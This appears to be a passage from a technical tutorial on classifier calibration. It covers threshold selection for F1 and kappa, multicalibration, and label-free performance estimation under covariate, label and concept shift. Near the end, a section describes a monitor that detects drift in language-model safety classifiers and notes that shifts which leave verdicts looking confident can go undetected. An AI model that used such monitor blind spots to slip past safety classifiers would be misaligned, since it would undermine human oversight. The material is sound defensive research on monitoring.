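| Shifted upward (odds tripled) | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.55 |

With the overconfident scores, we pick the worse rule, expecting a kappa of 0.66 but getting 0.50. Squaring the odds lowers group 2's score from 0.45 to 0.40, and the inflated kappa raises the threshold to about 0.44, so group 2 falls below it. The other two distortions give bad estimates but happen to lead to the right decision.

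An upward shift lowers F1 more. In example A with the odds tripled, the expected F1 is 0.75 for flagging groups 1 and 2, 0.81 for flagging the first three groups and 0.82 for flagging everybody. Someone who follows the scores would therefore flag all 40 people, which gives a measured F1 of 0.67 when 0.75 was attainable.

### What F1 and kappa reward

Even with correct scores, maximising a metric can lead to odd decisions. If a classifier can't tell the cases apart at all, F1 is highest when every case is predicted positive, however rare positives are. Lipton and colleagues ran into this problem when they assigned 26,853 subject terms to biomedical articles and chose each term's threshold to maximise the F1 averaged over terms. The classifier had almost no information about some rare terms. For "Platypus", the highest achievable F1 was about 0.0005, which put the threshold at about 0.0002,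 and 980 documents received the label. Maximising kappa doesn't favour labelling everything positive in this way, because kappa is zero for an uninformative classifier whatever one predicts.

The threshold for F1 also depends on the other cases in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case with a probability of 0.1. If that is the highest probability in the batch, the case should be predicted positive. If the batch contains many other cases, all with a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is 1/3, so the same case should be predicted negative.

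Ferrer also objects that F1 favours whichever of two classifiers flags more cases when both make the same number of errors. This is because one minus F1 equals the number of errors divided by the sum of the positives and the predicted positives. With 100 positives, for example, a classifier with 40 misses and no false alarms has an F1 of 0.75, one with 20 misses and 20 false alarms has 0.80, and one with no misses and 40 false alarms has 0.83. If misses are worse than false alarms, Ferrer prefers to express that with explicit costs.

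When positives are rare, maximising F1 can cause the opposite problem, with most positives missed. Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, study two classes that follow normal distributions with means one standard deviation apart. The threshold that maximises F1 finds 45% of the positives at a base rate of 10%, 14% at a base rate of 1%, and 3% at a base rate of 0.1%. Maximising kappa has a similar effect. As the base rate falls, the scores of typical positives fall faster than the best threshold, so fewer positives exceed it.

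The proposed remedy for kappa adds a constant d to its denominator. The result is a weighted average of kappa and a measure that ignores the base rate (recall plus the share of negatives correctly identified, minus 1). With d = 0.1, the best rule flags every case whose features are at least 11 times as common among positives as among negatives, no matter how rare positives are. But someone has to choose d, and the choice is harder to explain to a doctor or a bank than a ratio of costs.

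### Ordered grades

For quadratic weighted kappa, the predictions are grades instead of yes or no, so there are several thresholds to choose. It helps to let the predicted grade f be any number at first. With Y for the true grade and μ for its average, some algebra turns the definition into

quadratic weighted kappa = 2·Cov(f, Y) / [Var(f) + Var(Y) + (mean of f − μ)²]

A prediction whose average differs from μ only enlarges the bottom. If the averages match, the expression is largest when f and Y also have the same spread, and it then equals their correlation. The prediction with the highest correlation is the expected grade given everything known about the case, which we can call m. So the best prediction is

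f = μ + (σ_Y/σ_m)(m − μ)

where σ stands for a standard deviation. Nedel'ko (2018), in *On the maximization of quadratic weighted kappa*, derives this result: a linear transformation of the expected grade that matches the true grades in mean and variance.

The stretching can be drastic. Suppose 30 essays fall into three groups of ten, and the probabilities of grades 0, 1 and 2 are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in the first group, (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) in the second and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) in the third. The expected grades are 0.7, 1 and 1.3. If we round them, every essay gets a 1 and quadratic weighted kappa is zero. The standard deviation of the true grades is 3.33 times that of the expected grades, so the formula stretches the predictions to 0, 1 and 2, and quadratic weighted kappa rises to 0.30.

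Nedel'ko doubts that the metric is a good target, because optimising it distorts the forecast without improving it statistically. In this example, the average squared error is 0.61 for the expected grades and 0.93 for the stretched ones, which is worse than the 0.67 from giving every essay a 1.

In general the stretched predictions aren't whole grades, and rounding them is almost right. For a fixed value κ, the top of the fraction minus κ times the bottom equals −κ times the average of (f − t)², plus terms that don't depend on f, where

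t = μ + (m − μ)/κ

The best whole grade is therefore the one nearest to t, where t is calculated with κ set to the highest value that whole grades can reach. That value is usually a little lower than the unrestricted maximum σ_m/σ_Y, so the predictions need slightly more stretching before rounding. With only grades 0 and 1, rounding t at one half gives the same threshold as for ordinary kappa. In example B, unrestricted predictions could reach a κ of 0.63, and yes-or-no predictions reach 0.55. Rounding the unrestricted solution would put the threshold at 0.43 instead of 0.41, which makes no difference for these four groups.

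This use of the scores does not require full calibration, because it depends only on the expected grade of each case and the mean and spread of the true grades. If the mean and spread come from labelled data, an error that only shifts or stretches all the expected grades cancels out.

### Tuning the threshold on labelled data

Trying every threshold on labelled cases and keeping the one with the highest measured metric avoids relying on the probabilities. Ye and colleagues prove that, for F1, if the scores rank cases in the same order as the true probabilities, some threshold on the scores is as good as the best possible classifier. With enough labelled cases, tuning the threshold this way would find the rule with a kappa of 0.55 from any of the distorted scores in example B.

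They also compared three ways of maximising F1 with logistic regression. The first trusts the fitted probabilities and picks the predictions with the highest expected F1. The second tunes a threshold on the training labels. The third trains the model on a smoothed version of F1, in which probabilities replace yes-or-no decisions, and then tunes a threshold. The table gives F1 in percent, averaged over topics for the Reuters news articles:

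| Data | Highest expected F1 | Tuned threshold | Trained on smoothed F1 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 5% positive, no intercept in the model | 75.2 | 91.8 | 92.4 | 91.7 |
| The same with an intercept | 90.8 | 90.2 | 89.6 | 91.7 |
| Simulated, both classes far from the origin | 67.8 | 89.3 | 96.9 | 97.7 |
| Reuters, all 90 topics | 39.9 | 36.6 | 37.3 | unknown |
| Reuters, 10 most common topics | 75.6 | 75.7 | 76.6 | unknown |

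Without an intercept, the model can't represent the low base rate, so its probabilities are wrong even though their order is nearly right. Tuning the threshold recovers almost all of the lost performance. In the third row, tuning the threshold only partly corrects for the poor fitted probabilities, and training on the metric does much better. Using the probabilities works best on the full set of Reuters topics, many of which have very few positive articles to tune on.

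Maximising expected F1 for each batch also has an advantage over a fixed threshold when batches are small, because the cutoff can adapt to the cases in the batch. The best predictions always label the k highest-scoring cases positive for some k, so a batch of n cases requires comparing only n + 1 options, as *Optimal Decision-Theoretic Classification Using Non-Decomposable Performance Metrics* describes. In batches of 100 simulated cases with 5% positives, Ye and colleagues got an average F1 of 63.3 this way from the true probabilities, against 60.7 from one fixed threshold.

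A fixed threshold can fail badly when the mix of cases changes. Ye and colleagues trained on a balanced population and tested only on cases with a true chance below 0.5. The tuned threshold gave an F1 of 11, while using the fitted probabilities to choose the predictions gave 36. Even with the true probabilities, the figures were 21 and 38. The best achievable F1 had fallen, so the threshold should have fallen too.

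#### How many labels does tuning need?

Tuning compares noisy measurements, so the wrong rule often scores higher in a small sample. If we label ten people per group in example B and measure kappa for both rules, flagging group 1 alone scores higher about 35% of the time. With 100 per group, this still happens about 16% of the time.

We can use the same labels to recalibrate the scores first and then choose the rule with the highest expected kappa. If we fit a temperature to the overconfident scores, we choose the wrong rule about 22% of the time with ten people per group, and well under 1% of the time with 100. Every label helps to estimate the one temperature, whereas a direct comparison of the two rules depends mostly on the labels in group 2. The comparison slightly favours recalibration, since temperature scaling has exactly the right form for this distortion. A very flexible recalibration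 map would lose the advantage. For fixed costs, O'Brien and colleagues note that isotonic recalibration followed by the theoretical threshold is equivalent to picking the threshold from the ROC curve.

F1 is especially prone to this kind of overfitting when positives are rare. With an uninformative classifier and 5,000 labelled cases, 50 of them positive, flagging everyone gives an F1 of 0.020. If the single highest-scoring case happens to be positive, which has a 1% chance, flagging it alone gives 2/51 = 0.039. Flagging only the top two cases, the top three, and so on can also beat flagging everyone by chance. Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse, since the score of the threshold that looks best is partly due to luck. In their simulations with a million cases each, tuning at low base rates usually led to flagging very few cases, although flagging everyone was the best policy.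 The metric measured on the tuning data is therefore too high on average, and an unbiased estimate requires labelled cases that were not used for tuning.

### Training for the metric

Changing the threshold cannot fix scores that are in the wrong order. The order can be wrong when the model is too simple to represent the true probabilities, as a model with a straight-line boundary often is. Training with log loss then balances errors across all cases, while F1 or kappa may depend mostly on the cases near one threshold. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) gives a two-dimensional example in which the best straight line for an F-measure runs in quite a different direction from the one a standard method finds.

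F1 isn't an average over cases, so it can't be optimised case by case. Mao and colleagues get around this as the guessing method above does. They guess the best achievable value, which turns the metric into a set of costs for the four cells. They then replace those costs with a smooth loss, train a model on it, and adjust the guess by binary search. In their experiments, this method did better than earlier ones. Its guarantees cover the family of models actually in use and a finite number of training cases, whereas the guarantee for the two-step method of Koyejo and colleagues holds only in the limit of infinite data and requires probability estimates that converge to the truth.

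Bao and Sugiyama (2019), in *Calibrated Surrogate Maximization of Linear-fractional Utility in Binary Classification*, instead maximise a smooth quantity that is never higher than the metric, so raising it far enough must raise the metric too. They argue that estimating probabilities takes many labelled cases and that retraining with many different weights is slow. In their benchmarks, direct training had its clearest advantage when the training set was extremely small.

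Even a model trained to optimise a metric can benefit from a tuned threshold. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) describes an artificial dataset of 100,000 cases, about 2% of them positive, on which the highest possible F1 is 67.5%. Without threshold tuning, the best classifier reached 58.0%. With tuning, two methods reached the optimum, including a support vector machine designed to optimise metrics such as F1.

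Recalibrating and then computing the threshold from the formula is a good default when labels are scarce, batches are small, or the metric may change later. With plenty of labels from a stable population, tuning the threshold is simpler and doesn't require accurate probabilities. Training for the metric makes sense mainly when the model is known to be too simple and the metric is the actual goal. The resulting classifier suits only that metric, and its scores generally aren't probabilities, so any other use requires recalibration or a new model.

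### Building the costs into the probabilities

MetaCal, the cost-aware method described earlier, adjusts the scores instead of the threshold. If underestimates cost five times as much as overestimates, its target is five-sixths. Raising an estimate slightly adds 1 unit of cost if it was already too high and removes 5 if it was too low, so the two balance when the chance that it is too high is 5/6. *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* extends the approach to costs that aren't proportional to the size of the error.

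Deliberately inflated scores distort an expected kappa or F1 just as accidentally inflated ones do. Someone who inflates scores to give patients a cautious estimate should therefore also keep the calibrated scores and use them to set the decision threshold.

### One set of scores for every metric

Calibrated scores let each user pick a threshold to suit their own losses from false alarms and misses, but ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee that the resulting decisions will beat a simple rule of thumb. In group 2 of example A, everybody scores 0.6, but the true chance is 0.8 for the women and 0.4 for the men. If the loss is 7 for a false alarm and 3 for a miss, the threshold is 0.7 and we flag only group 1. This gives 1 false alarm and 11 misses, for a total loss of 7 + 33 = 40. A rule that flags group 1 and the women in group 2 gives 2 false alarms and 7 misses, for a total loss of 14 +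 21 = 35.

Theoretical computer scientists call a predictor an omnipredictor if it avoids this for a whole collection of rival rules and a whole collection of losses at once. After training, each user converts the scores into decisions that suit their own loss, without retraining, and does at least about as well as the best rival. A sufficient condition is that the scores stay calibrated among the cases that each rival rule flags and among those it doesn't:

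P(Y = 1 | S = s, c = v) = s

for every score s, every rival rule c and both of its decisions v. This is calibration within subgroups, with the rival rules defining the subgroups, and it is often called multicalibration.

To prove this, take all the cases with score s to which a rival gives the decision v. Their share of positives is s, so the rival's average loss on them is s times the loss of v on a positive plus (1 − s) times the loss of v on a negative. The user who decides from the score picks the decision that minimises this sum, so the user's average loss on these cases can't be higher. This is true for every s and v, and therefore overall, whichever loss is used.

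The result also holds for kappa and F1, although they aren't averages over cases. Under the condition, the scores of the cases that a rival flags add up to the correct number of true positives, so the rival's expected kappa equals its actual kappa. Some threshold on the scores has the highest expected kappa of any rule. Its expected kappa also equals its actual kappa, so no rival in the collection can have a higher actual kappa.

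In practice the condition holds only approximately, and the guarantee weakens accordingly. A typical algorithm looks for a rival rule and a range of scores where the average score differs from the share of positives, corrects those scores, and repeats. Each correction lowers the Brier score by the share of cases affected times the square of the gap. Raising the women's scores from 0.6 to 0.8 affects an eighth of the cases and so lowers the Brier score by 0.005. The Brier score lies between 0 and 1, so the algorithm can make at most 200 corrections of that size or larger.

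Finding the gaps takes the most work. Twenty rival rules and ten score ranges already make 400 groups to check, and each needs enough labelled cases to tell a real gap from noise. If the rivals are all the rules that some family of models can express, nobody can list them all, and the search for a gap becomes a separate learning problem. The search also needs the features, not just the scores, so users of a commercial model that returns only a number can't do it unless they have the inputs. For a user with one metric and a stable population, checking calibration near a single threshold takes far less work.

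## Can calibrated scores replace labels when the data change?

A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays a loan. If its risk classifier starts to fail in the meantime, the labels that would reveal the problem arrive after the losses. The lender could instead compute an expected metric from the scores alone every day and act when it falls.

The usual alternative is to monitor the inputs for changes. In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) object that many such changes barely affect performance, and that the size of an input change can't be converted into a change in accuracy or F1.

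But relying on expected metrics is circular. They are correct if the scores are calibrated on the new data, and checking that requires the missing labels.

### Two worlds with the same scores

Suppose the classifier from example A screens payments, and "positive" means fraudulent. In the first scenario, nothing has changed since the bank last had labels. In the second, fraudsters and honest customers have swapped habits, so the chance of fraud is now 0.2 in group 1 and 0.9 in group 4. Each group's share of payments and each payment's score are the same in both scenarios.

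| | Nothing changed | Habits swapped |
|---|---|---|
| True chances, groups 1 to 4 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.3, 0.9 |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Measured AUROC | 0.80 | 0.275 |
| Measured kappa | 0.50 | −0.20 |

A method that uses the new payments and the old labelled ones receives the same data in both worlds, so it must give the same AUROC estimate in both. That estimate is wrong by at least 0.26 in one of them. More data, a better algorithm or knowing the new base rate wouldn't help.

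Some changes of this kind also affect the inputs, but no method can detect all of them without labels. Every method below therefore assumes something about how the data have changed.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The three standard assumptions have different consequences for a classifier that used to be calibrated:

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Calibration | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
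| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | The chance of a positive for given inputs | Survives if each score is the true chance given the inputs, but can otherwise fail | Can change |
| Label shift | The base rate | What positives look like, and what negatives look like | Fails, with all odds wrong by the same factor | Unchanged |
| Concept shift | The chance of a positive for given inputs | The mix of inputs | Usually fails | Can change |

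Kivimäki and colleagues give an example of each type of shift. A diagnostic model is subject to covariate shift if its training data came from an unrepresentative part of the population. An epidemic causes label shift, because the disease becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same. Fraud detection is prone to concept shift because fraudsters adapt.

Unlabelled data can't always distinguish even covariate shift from label shift. Suppose the groups of example A, which used to be equally common, now make up 9%, 21%, 33% and 37% of cases. This could be a covariate shift that leaves each group's true chances unchanged, or a label shift in which the base rate has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, which divides everyone's odds by 9.

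| | If it is covariate shift | If it is label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Precision at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Metrics computed from the unchanged scores match the first column. If the change is really a label shift, estimated accuracy is nearly right, but estimated precision is almost three times too high.

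Someone who knows that it is a label shift can find the new base rate without labels. On the old data, the classifier flagged 75% of positives and 25% of negatives. It now flags 30% of all cases, so the new base rate π′ satisfies

0.75π′ + 0.25(1 − π′) = 0.30

which gives π′ = 0.10. The base-rate correction described earlier then restores calibration. But if the change is a covariate shift, the same calculation still gives 0.10, and the true base rate is 0.38.

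In practice, several things may change at once. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) shows that, under further assumptions, model performance can still be estimated when the labels and a few features shift together. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers population changes that coincide with faults in the data.

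### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest methods estimate only accuracy, and use only the classifier's confidence in its predicted class.

- Average confidence takes the mean confidence on the new data as the estimated accuracy.
- Difference of confidences starts from the accuracy on old labelled data and subtracts the fall in mean confidence since then. (The original version instead learns how accuracy depends on this fall from artificially shifted datasets.)
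- Average thresholded confidence finds a cut-off such that the share of old cases with confidence above it equals the old accuracy. The share of new cases above the same cut-off is the estimate.

If a covariate shift changes the group shares in the overconfident version of example A to 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, true accuracy falls from 0.75 to 0.69. Average confidence gives an estimate of 0.81, which is far too high. Difference of confidences subtracts the 0.06 drop in mean confidence (from 0.87 to 0.81) from the old accuracy, and correctly gives 0.69. This works because the classifier is about as overconfident as it was before the shift.

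For thresholded confidence, the cut-off has to lie between the confidence of group 2 (0.69) and that of group 3 (0.84), because 75% of the old cases were in groups other than group 2. In the new data, 60% of cases are above the cut-off, so the estimated accuracy is 0.60. The method in effect counts every case below the cut-off as an error, although 60% of the predictions in group 2 are correct. On the old data, the errors it missed in the other groups offset this.

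Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, prove that average confidence is an unbiased estimate of accuracy if the confidences are calibrated on the new data. They also compared the three methods on artificial data with two features, using the simple version of difference of confidences. They trained seven kinds of classifier on data with 20% hard cases, and raised that share to as much as 60% without changing any case's true chance. The table gives the average error in percentage points on batches of 500 cases, for data where the ideal boundary between the classes was a straight line and for data where it was curved:

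| Method | Straight, raw scores | Straight, recalibrated | Curved, raw scores | Curved, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 2.4 | 1.3 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| Difference of confidences | 3.2 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.6 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 12.6 |

No method was best in every case. For random forests with the straight boundary and the largest shift, thresholded confidence on the raw scores was off by 1.6 points, compared with 2.9 for recalibrated average confidence. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether recalibration helps. Kivimäki and colleagues suspect the disagreement arose because those studies didn't report calibration errors. In their data, the error of recalibrated average confidence was almost perfectly correlated with calibration error on the shifted data (0.98 and 0.99 for the two kinds of boundary).

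The worst results show that good calibration on old data guarantees little about calibration on new data. Logistic regression has a straight decision boundary, so its scores didn't separate easy cases from hard ones on the curved data. Once recalibrated, it had a calibration error of only 0.1 points on data from before the shift. At the largest shift, its accuracy had fallen from 80% to 52%, and its average confidence was off by 27 points. This was a pure covariate shift, the kind that most of these methods assume.

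### Recalibrating for the new inputs

Białek and colleagues' method, PAPE (probabilistic adaptive performance estimation), tries to prevent such failures by recalibrating the scores for each new batch:

1. Mix old labelled cases with the new unlabelled ones, and train a second classifier to tell old from new using the features.
2. If this classifier gives an old case a probability h of being new, weight the case by h/(1 − h), times the number of old cases divided by the number of new ones.
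3. Fit a recalibration map on the old cases with these weights.
4. Apply the map to the new scores, and compute the expected confusion matrix and the metrics from it.

In the earlier example, women go from 50% to 75% of the people who score 0.6. If there are equally many old and new cases, a woman has a 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6 chance of being a new case, so her weight is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, as in the earlier calculation.

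The recalibrated scores are used only for estimation and don't affect the classifier's decisions, so the calibration map can be any regression model, even one that reverses the order of some scores.

Białek and colleagues prove that the error in estimated accuracy is at most the calibration error that remains on the new data, apart from sampling noise. For precision, the relevant calibration error is the one among the predicted positives. F1 has no such guarantee, and in the earlier example of rare fraud, a small calibration error badly distorted the F1 estimate.

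#### The census experiment

To test PAPE, Białek and colleagues used US census data for five prediction tasks in each of the 50 states. They trained five kinds of model on 2015 data, fitted the estimators on labelled 2016 data, and estimated performance on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. This gave 959 combinations of dataset and model, with a total of 36,557 batches.

The table gives average errors for PAPE and five of the seven alternatives. An error of 1 equals one standard error, which is how much the metric typically varies by chance between batches of the same size.

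| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume performance hasn't changed | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| Thresholded confidence | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Difference of confidences | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| Expected metric, ordinary recalibration | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Weighted metric on the old labelled cases | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

PAPE had the lowest error for all three metrics, but its lead over ordinary recalibration was small. Assuming no change would have given an error of about 0.8 even if performance had been completely stable, because batches differ by chance. That assumption was accurate enough when performance changed by less than about two standard errors, and PAPE was most useful for large changes.

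The fifth method in the table uses the same weights as PAPE but applies them directly to the old labels. A few old cases with large weights can then dominate the result. PAPE reduces this noise by first using the labels to fit a map.

On eight further datasets, some of which may include concept shift, PAPE again had the lowest errors for all three metrics. Its errors for AUROC (0.83) and F1 (0.67) were lower than on the census data, but its error for accuracy rose to 1.52, compared with 2.11 for assuming no change.

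PAPE can't correct for concept shift, and it has no basis for weighting when the new cases are unlike any of the old ones. Estimating the weights also becomes harder as the number of features grows. It isn't settled how the methods compare. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) proposes another way of weighting old cases, and reports that several existing estimators did poorly when performance changed a lot.

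### Precision, recall and F1

Many estimators can look good when tested only on accuracy. In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of metrics on three public collections of chest X-rays. For each collection and each of three conditions, such as fluid around the lungs, they trained a classifier and applied it to held-out images from all three collections.

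All methods estimated accuracy well on images from the same collection, with an average error of 0.007, but the error was about 0.05 on the other collections. An expected confusion matrix computed from the raw scores estimated AUROC about as well as it estimated accuracy, but it was much worse for recall and failed badly for precision and F1. Flühmann and colleagues suggest that the classifiers' considerable miscalibration caused this.

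The proposed remedy is to apply difference of confidences or thresholded confidence separately to the predicted positives and the predicted negatives. This makes sense because an expected confusion matrix needs the right average on each side of the threshold. On the X-rays, the thresholded version had the lowest errors overall.

However, every method performed poorly when Flühmann and colleagues changed the share of positive images from 38% to values between 5% and 95%. Measured AUROC stayed constant, as it should under label shift, but the scores lost their calibration. The label-shift example above shows why treating predicted positives and predicted negatives separately isn't enough. The mean score of the predicted positives falls only from 0.75 to 0.69, so difference of confidences lowers its precision estimate from 0.75 to 0.69, when the true precision is 0.25.

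#### Calibrating for the chosen metric

MOVAL, the tool by Li and colleagues that calibrates each class separately, fits its parameters according to the metric being estimated. For accuracy, it can set a temperature for each class so that mean confidence equals the share of correct predictions on old labelled data. For F1 and other metrics, it fits the parameters so that the estimated metric matches the measured one.

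Li and colleagues tested this on three image classification tasks with 197 shifts, including artificial image corruptions and skin photographs from other institutions. On average, calibrating by class reduced the error in estimated accuracy from 6.6 to 5.8 percentage points, in AUROC from 9.2 to 6.0, in F1 from 21 to 14, and in precision from 31 to 27. An error of 27 points in precision is still too large for most purposes. Li and colleagues recommend confirming precision on a labelled sample if the base rate has changed substantially or positives are extremely rare.

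The method did better at segmentation, where a network labels each pixel of a medical scan. The error in F1 fell from 13 to 5 points for two-dimensional images and from 15 to 5 for three-dimensional ones. The six tasks together covered 6,572 test settings.

Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes in how images are taken, such as a new scanner. They warn against relying on it when the population or the meaning of the labels changes. They describe it as fairly robust to label shift, but in a test on images from only the two rarest of ten classes, its accuracy estimate was off by 22 points, compared with 27 without separate calibration.

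#### How this fits with the theorem

Li and colleagues say that calibrating for accuracy isn't optimal for other metrics. This is compatible with the theorem by Kivimäki and colleagues that perfect calibration is enough to estimate the whole confusion matrix, because the two claims are about different kinds of calibration.

Calibrating for accuracy makes one average correct, while the theorem requires every score to be correct. Take the upward-shifted scores of example A, whose accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is 0.65. A temperature of about 1.94 brings mean confidence down to exactly 0.65. Expected accuracy is now right, but the scores are still too high on average:

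| | Accuracy | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Expected, after matching accuracy | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Expected, after full calibration | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In the last row, the probabilities are the true chances, but the decisions still come from the original shifted scores. When every probability is correct, calibrating separately for each metric brings no further improvement.

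Real recalibration maps are never perfect, so fitting one to match the metric of interest can be a sensible use of limited labels. But a match on old data doesn't guarantee a match on new data, and neither does the theorem, which assumes the scores are calibrated on the new data.

### Raising an alarm about a safety classifier

A monitor can raise an alarm without an accurate estimate of performance, as long as the scores change noticeably when performance drops. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) use confidence this way to monitor safety classifiers, which decide whether an exchange between a user and a language model is safe.

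They train two small logistic regressions on the safety classifier's internal activations, one for its "safe" verdicts and one for its "unsafe" verdicts. Each estimates the probability that a verdict conflicts with the written policy of the company running the system, and Platt scaling calibrates these probabilities. Their average estimates the error rate, just as average confidence estimates accuracy. The alarm goes off when verdicts look doubtful persistently more often than in normal traffic.

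In the main test, Sandoval and Topcu left one category of harmful material out of the regressions' training data, then gradually added material from that category to the traffic. They did this for ten categories, with ten runs each. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when material from the new category made up about 12% of traffic. Counting blocked exchanges wouldn't have worked as well, because harmful material that the classifier passes doesn't raise the count.

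After an alarm, the company labels a fresh sample and refits the two regressions. This restored the earlier performance in 79 of 100 simulated episodes within a fixed labelling budget, and in 87 when the only limit was the available data. For the remaining episodes, Sandoval and Topcu recommend retraining the safety classifier itself.

They acknowledge that a change can go undetected if it doesn't make the verdicts look more doubtful. Most of the labels in these experiments also came from another language model, which agreed well but not perfectly with human annotators (kappa of 0.84 on one dataset and 0.77 on the other).

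### What a few new labels can do

A small random sample of labelled cases from the new data can distinguish between situations that look the same without labels. In the label-shift example, expected precision was 0.69 but true precision was 0.25. Labelling a random sample of 50 predicted positives would give an estimate of about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06, which is enough to reveal the error.

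The same labels can correct an estimate. The corrected estimate of the base rate, for example, is the average score over all the new cases plus the average of (label − score) over the labelled ones. If the scores are too high, the second term is negative and brings the estimate down. The result is unbiased under any kind of shift, including concept shift, as long as the labelled cases are a random sample of the new data. The same correction works for each of the four cells of the confusion matrix.

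Good scores still help because they reduce the noise. In example A, the variance of a label is 0.25, but the variance of label minus score is 0.175. With many unlabelled cases, 100 labels combined with the calibrated scores are therefore as informative as 143 labels alone. In the label-shift example, where the scores are badly wrong, the correction is still valid, but 100 labels combined with the scores are only as informative as about 106 labels alone.

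The method by Shanmugam and colleagues mentioned earlier gets more out of the unlabelled cases by modelling how scores are distributed in each class:

1. Guess each unlabelled case's class from the average score of all the available classifiers.
2. Estimate the base rate and the distribution of the classifiers' scores in each class, using the known labels and the guesses.
3. Use Bayes' rule to turn these estimates into a new probability for each unlabelled case.
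4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, treating the probabilities as fractional labels.

The method's error was 2.4 times smaller than that of the next best method in tests on hospital records, online comments, molecules and two text collections. The accompanying theoretical analysis, for scores that follow bell curves, suggests that unlabelled data help most when the classifiers separate the classes well. The method assumes that all the data come from a single population, so it needs new labels after a shift.

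The number of labels needed depends on how small an error must be detected. With 100 random cases from example A, the average gap between label and score has a standard error of about 0.04, which is small enough to detect scores that are 0.1 too high. In the rare-fraud example, the scores of the unflagged payments were only 0.02 too high. Reducing the standard error there to 0.01 takes about 200 labelled payments, nearly all of them honest. Because the next concept shift may be just as invisible, the bank has to keep labelling a random sample of payments for as long as it uses the classifier.
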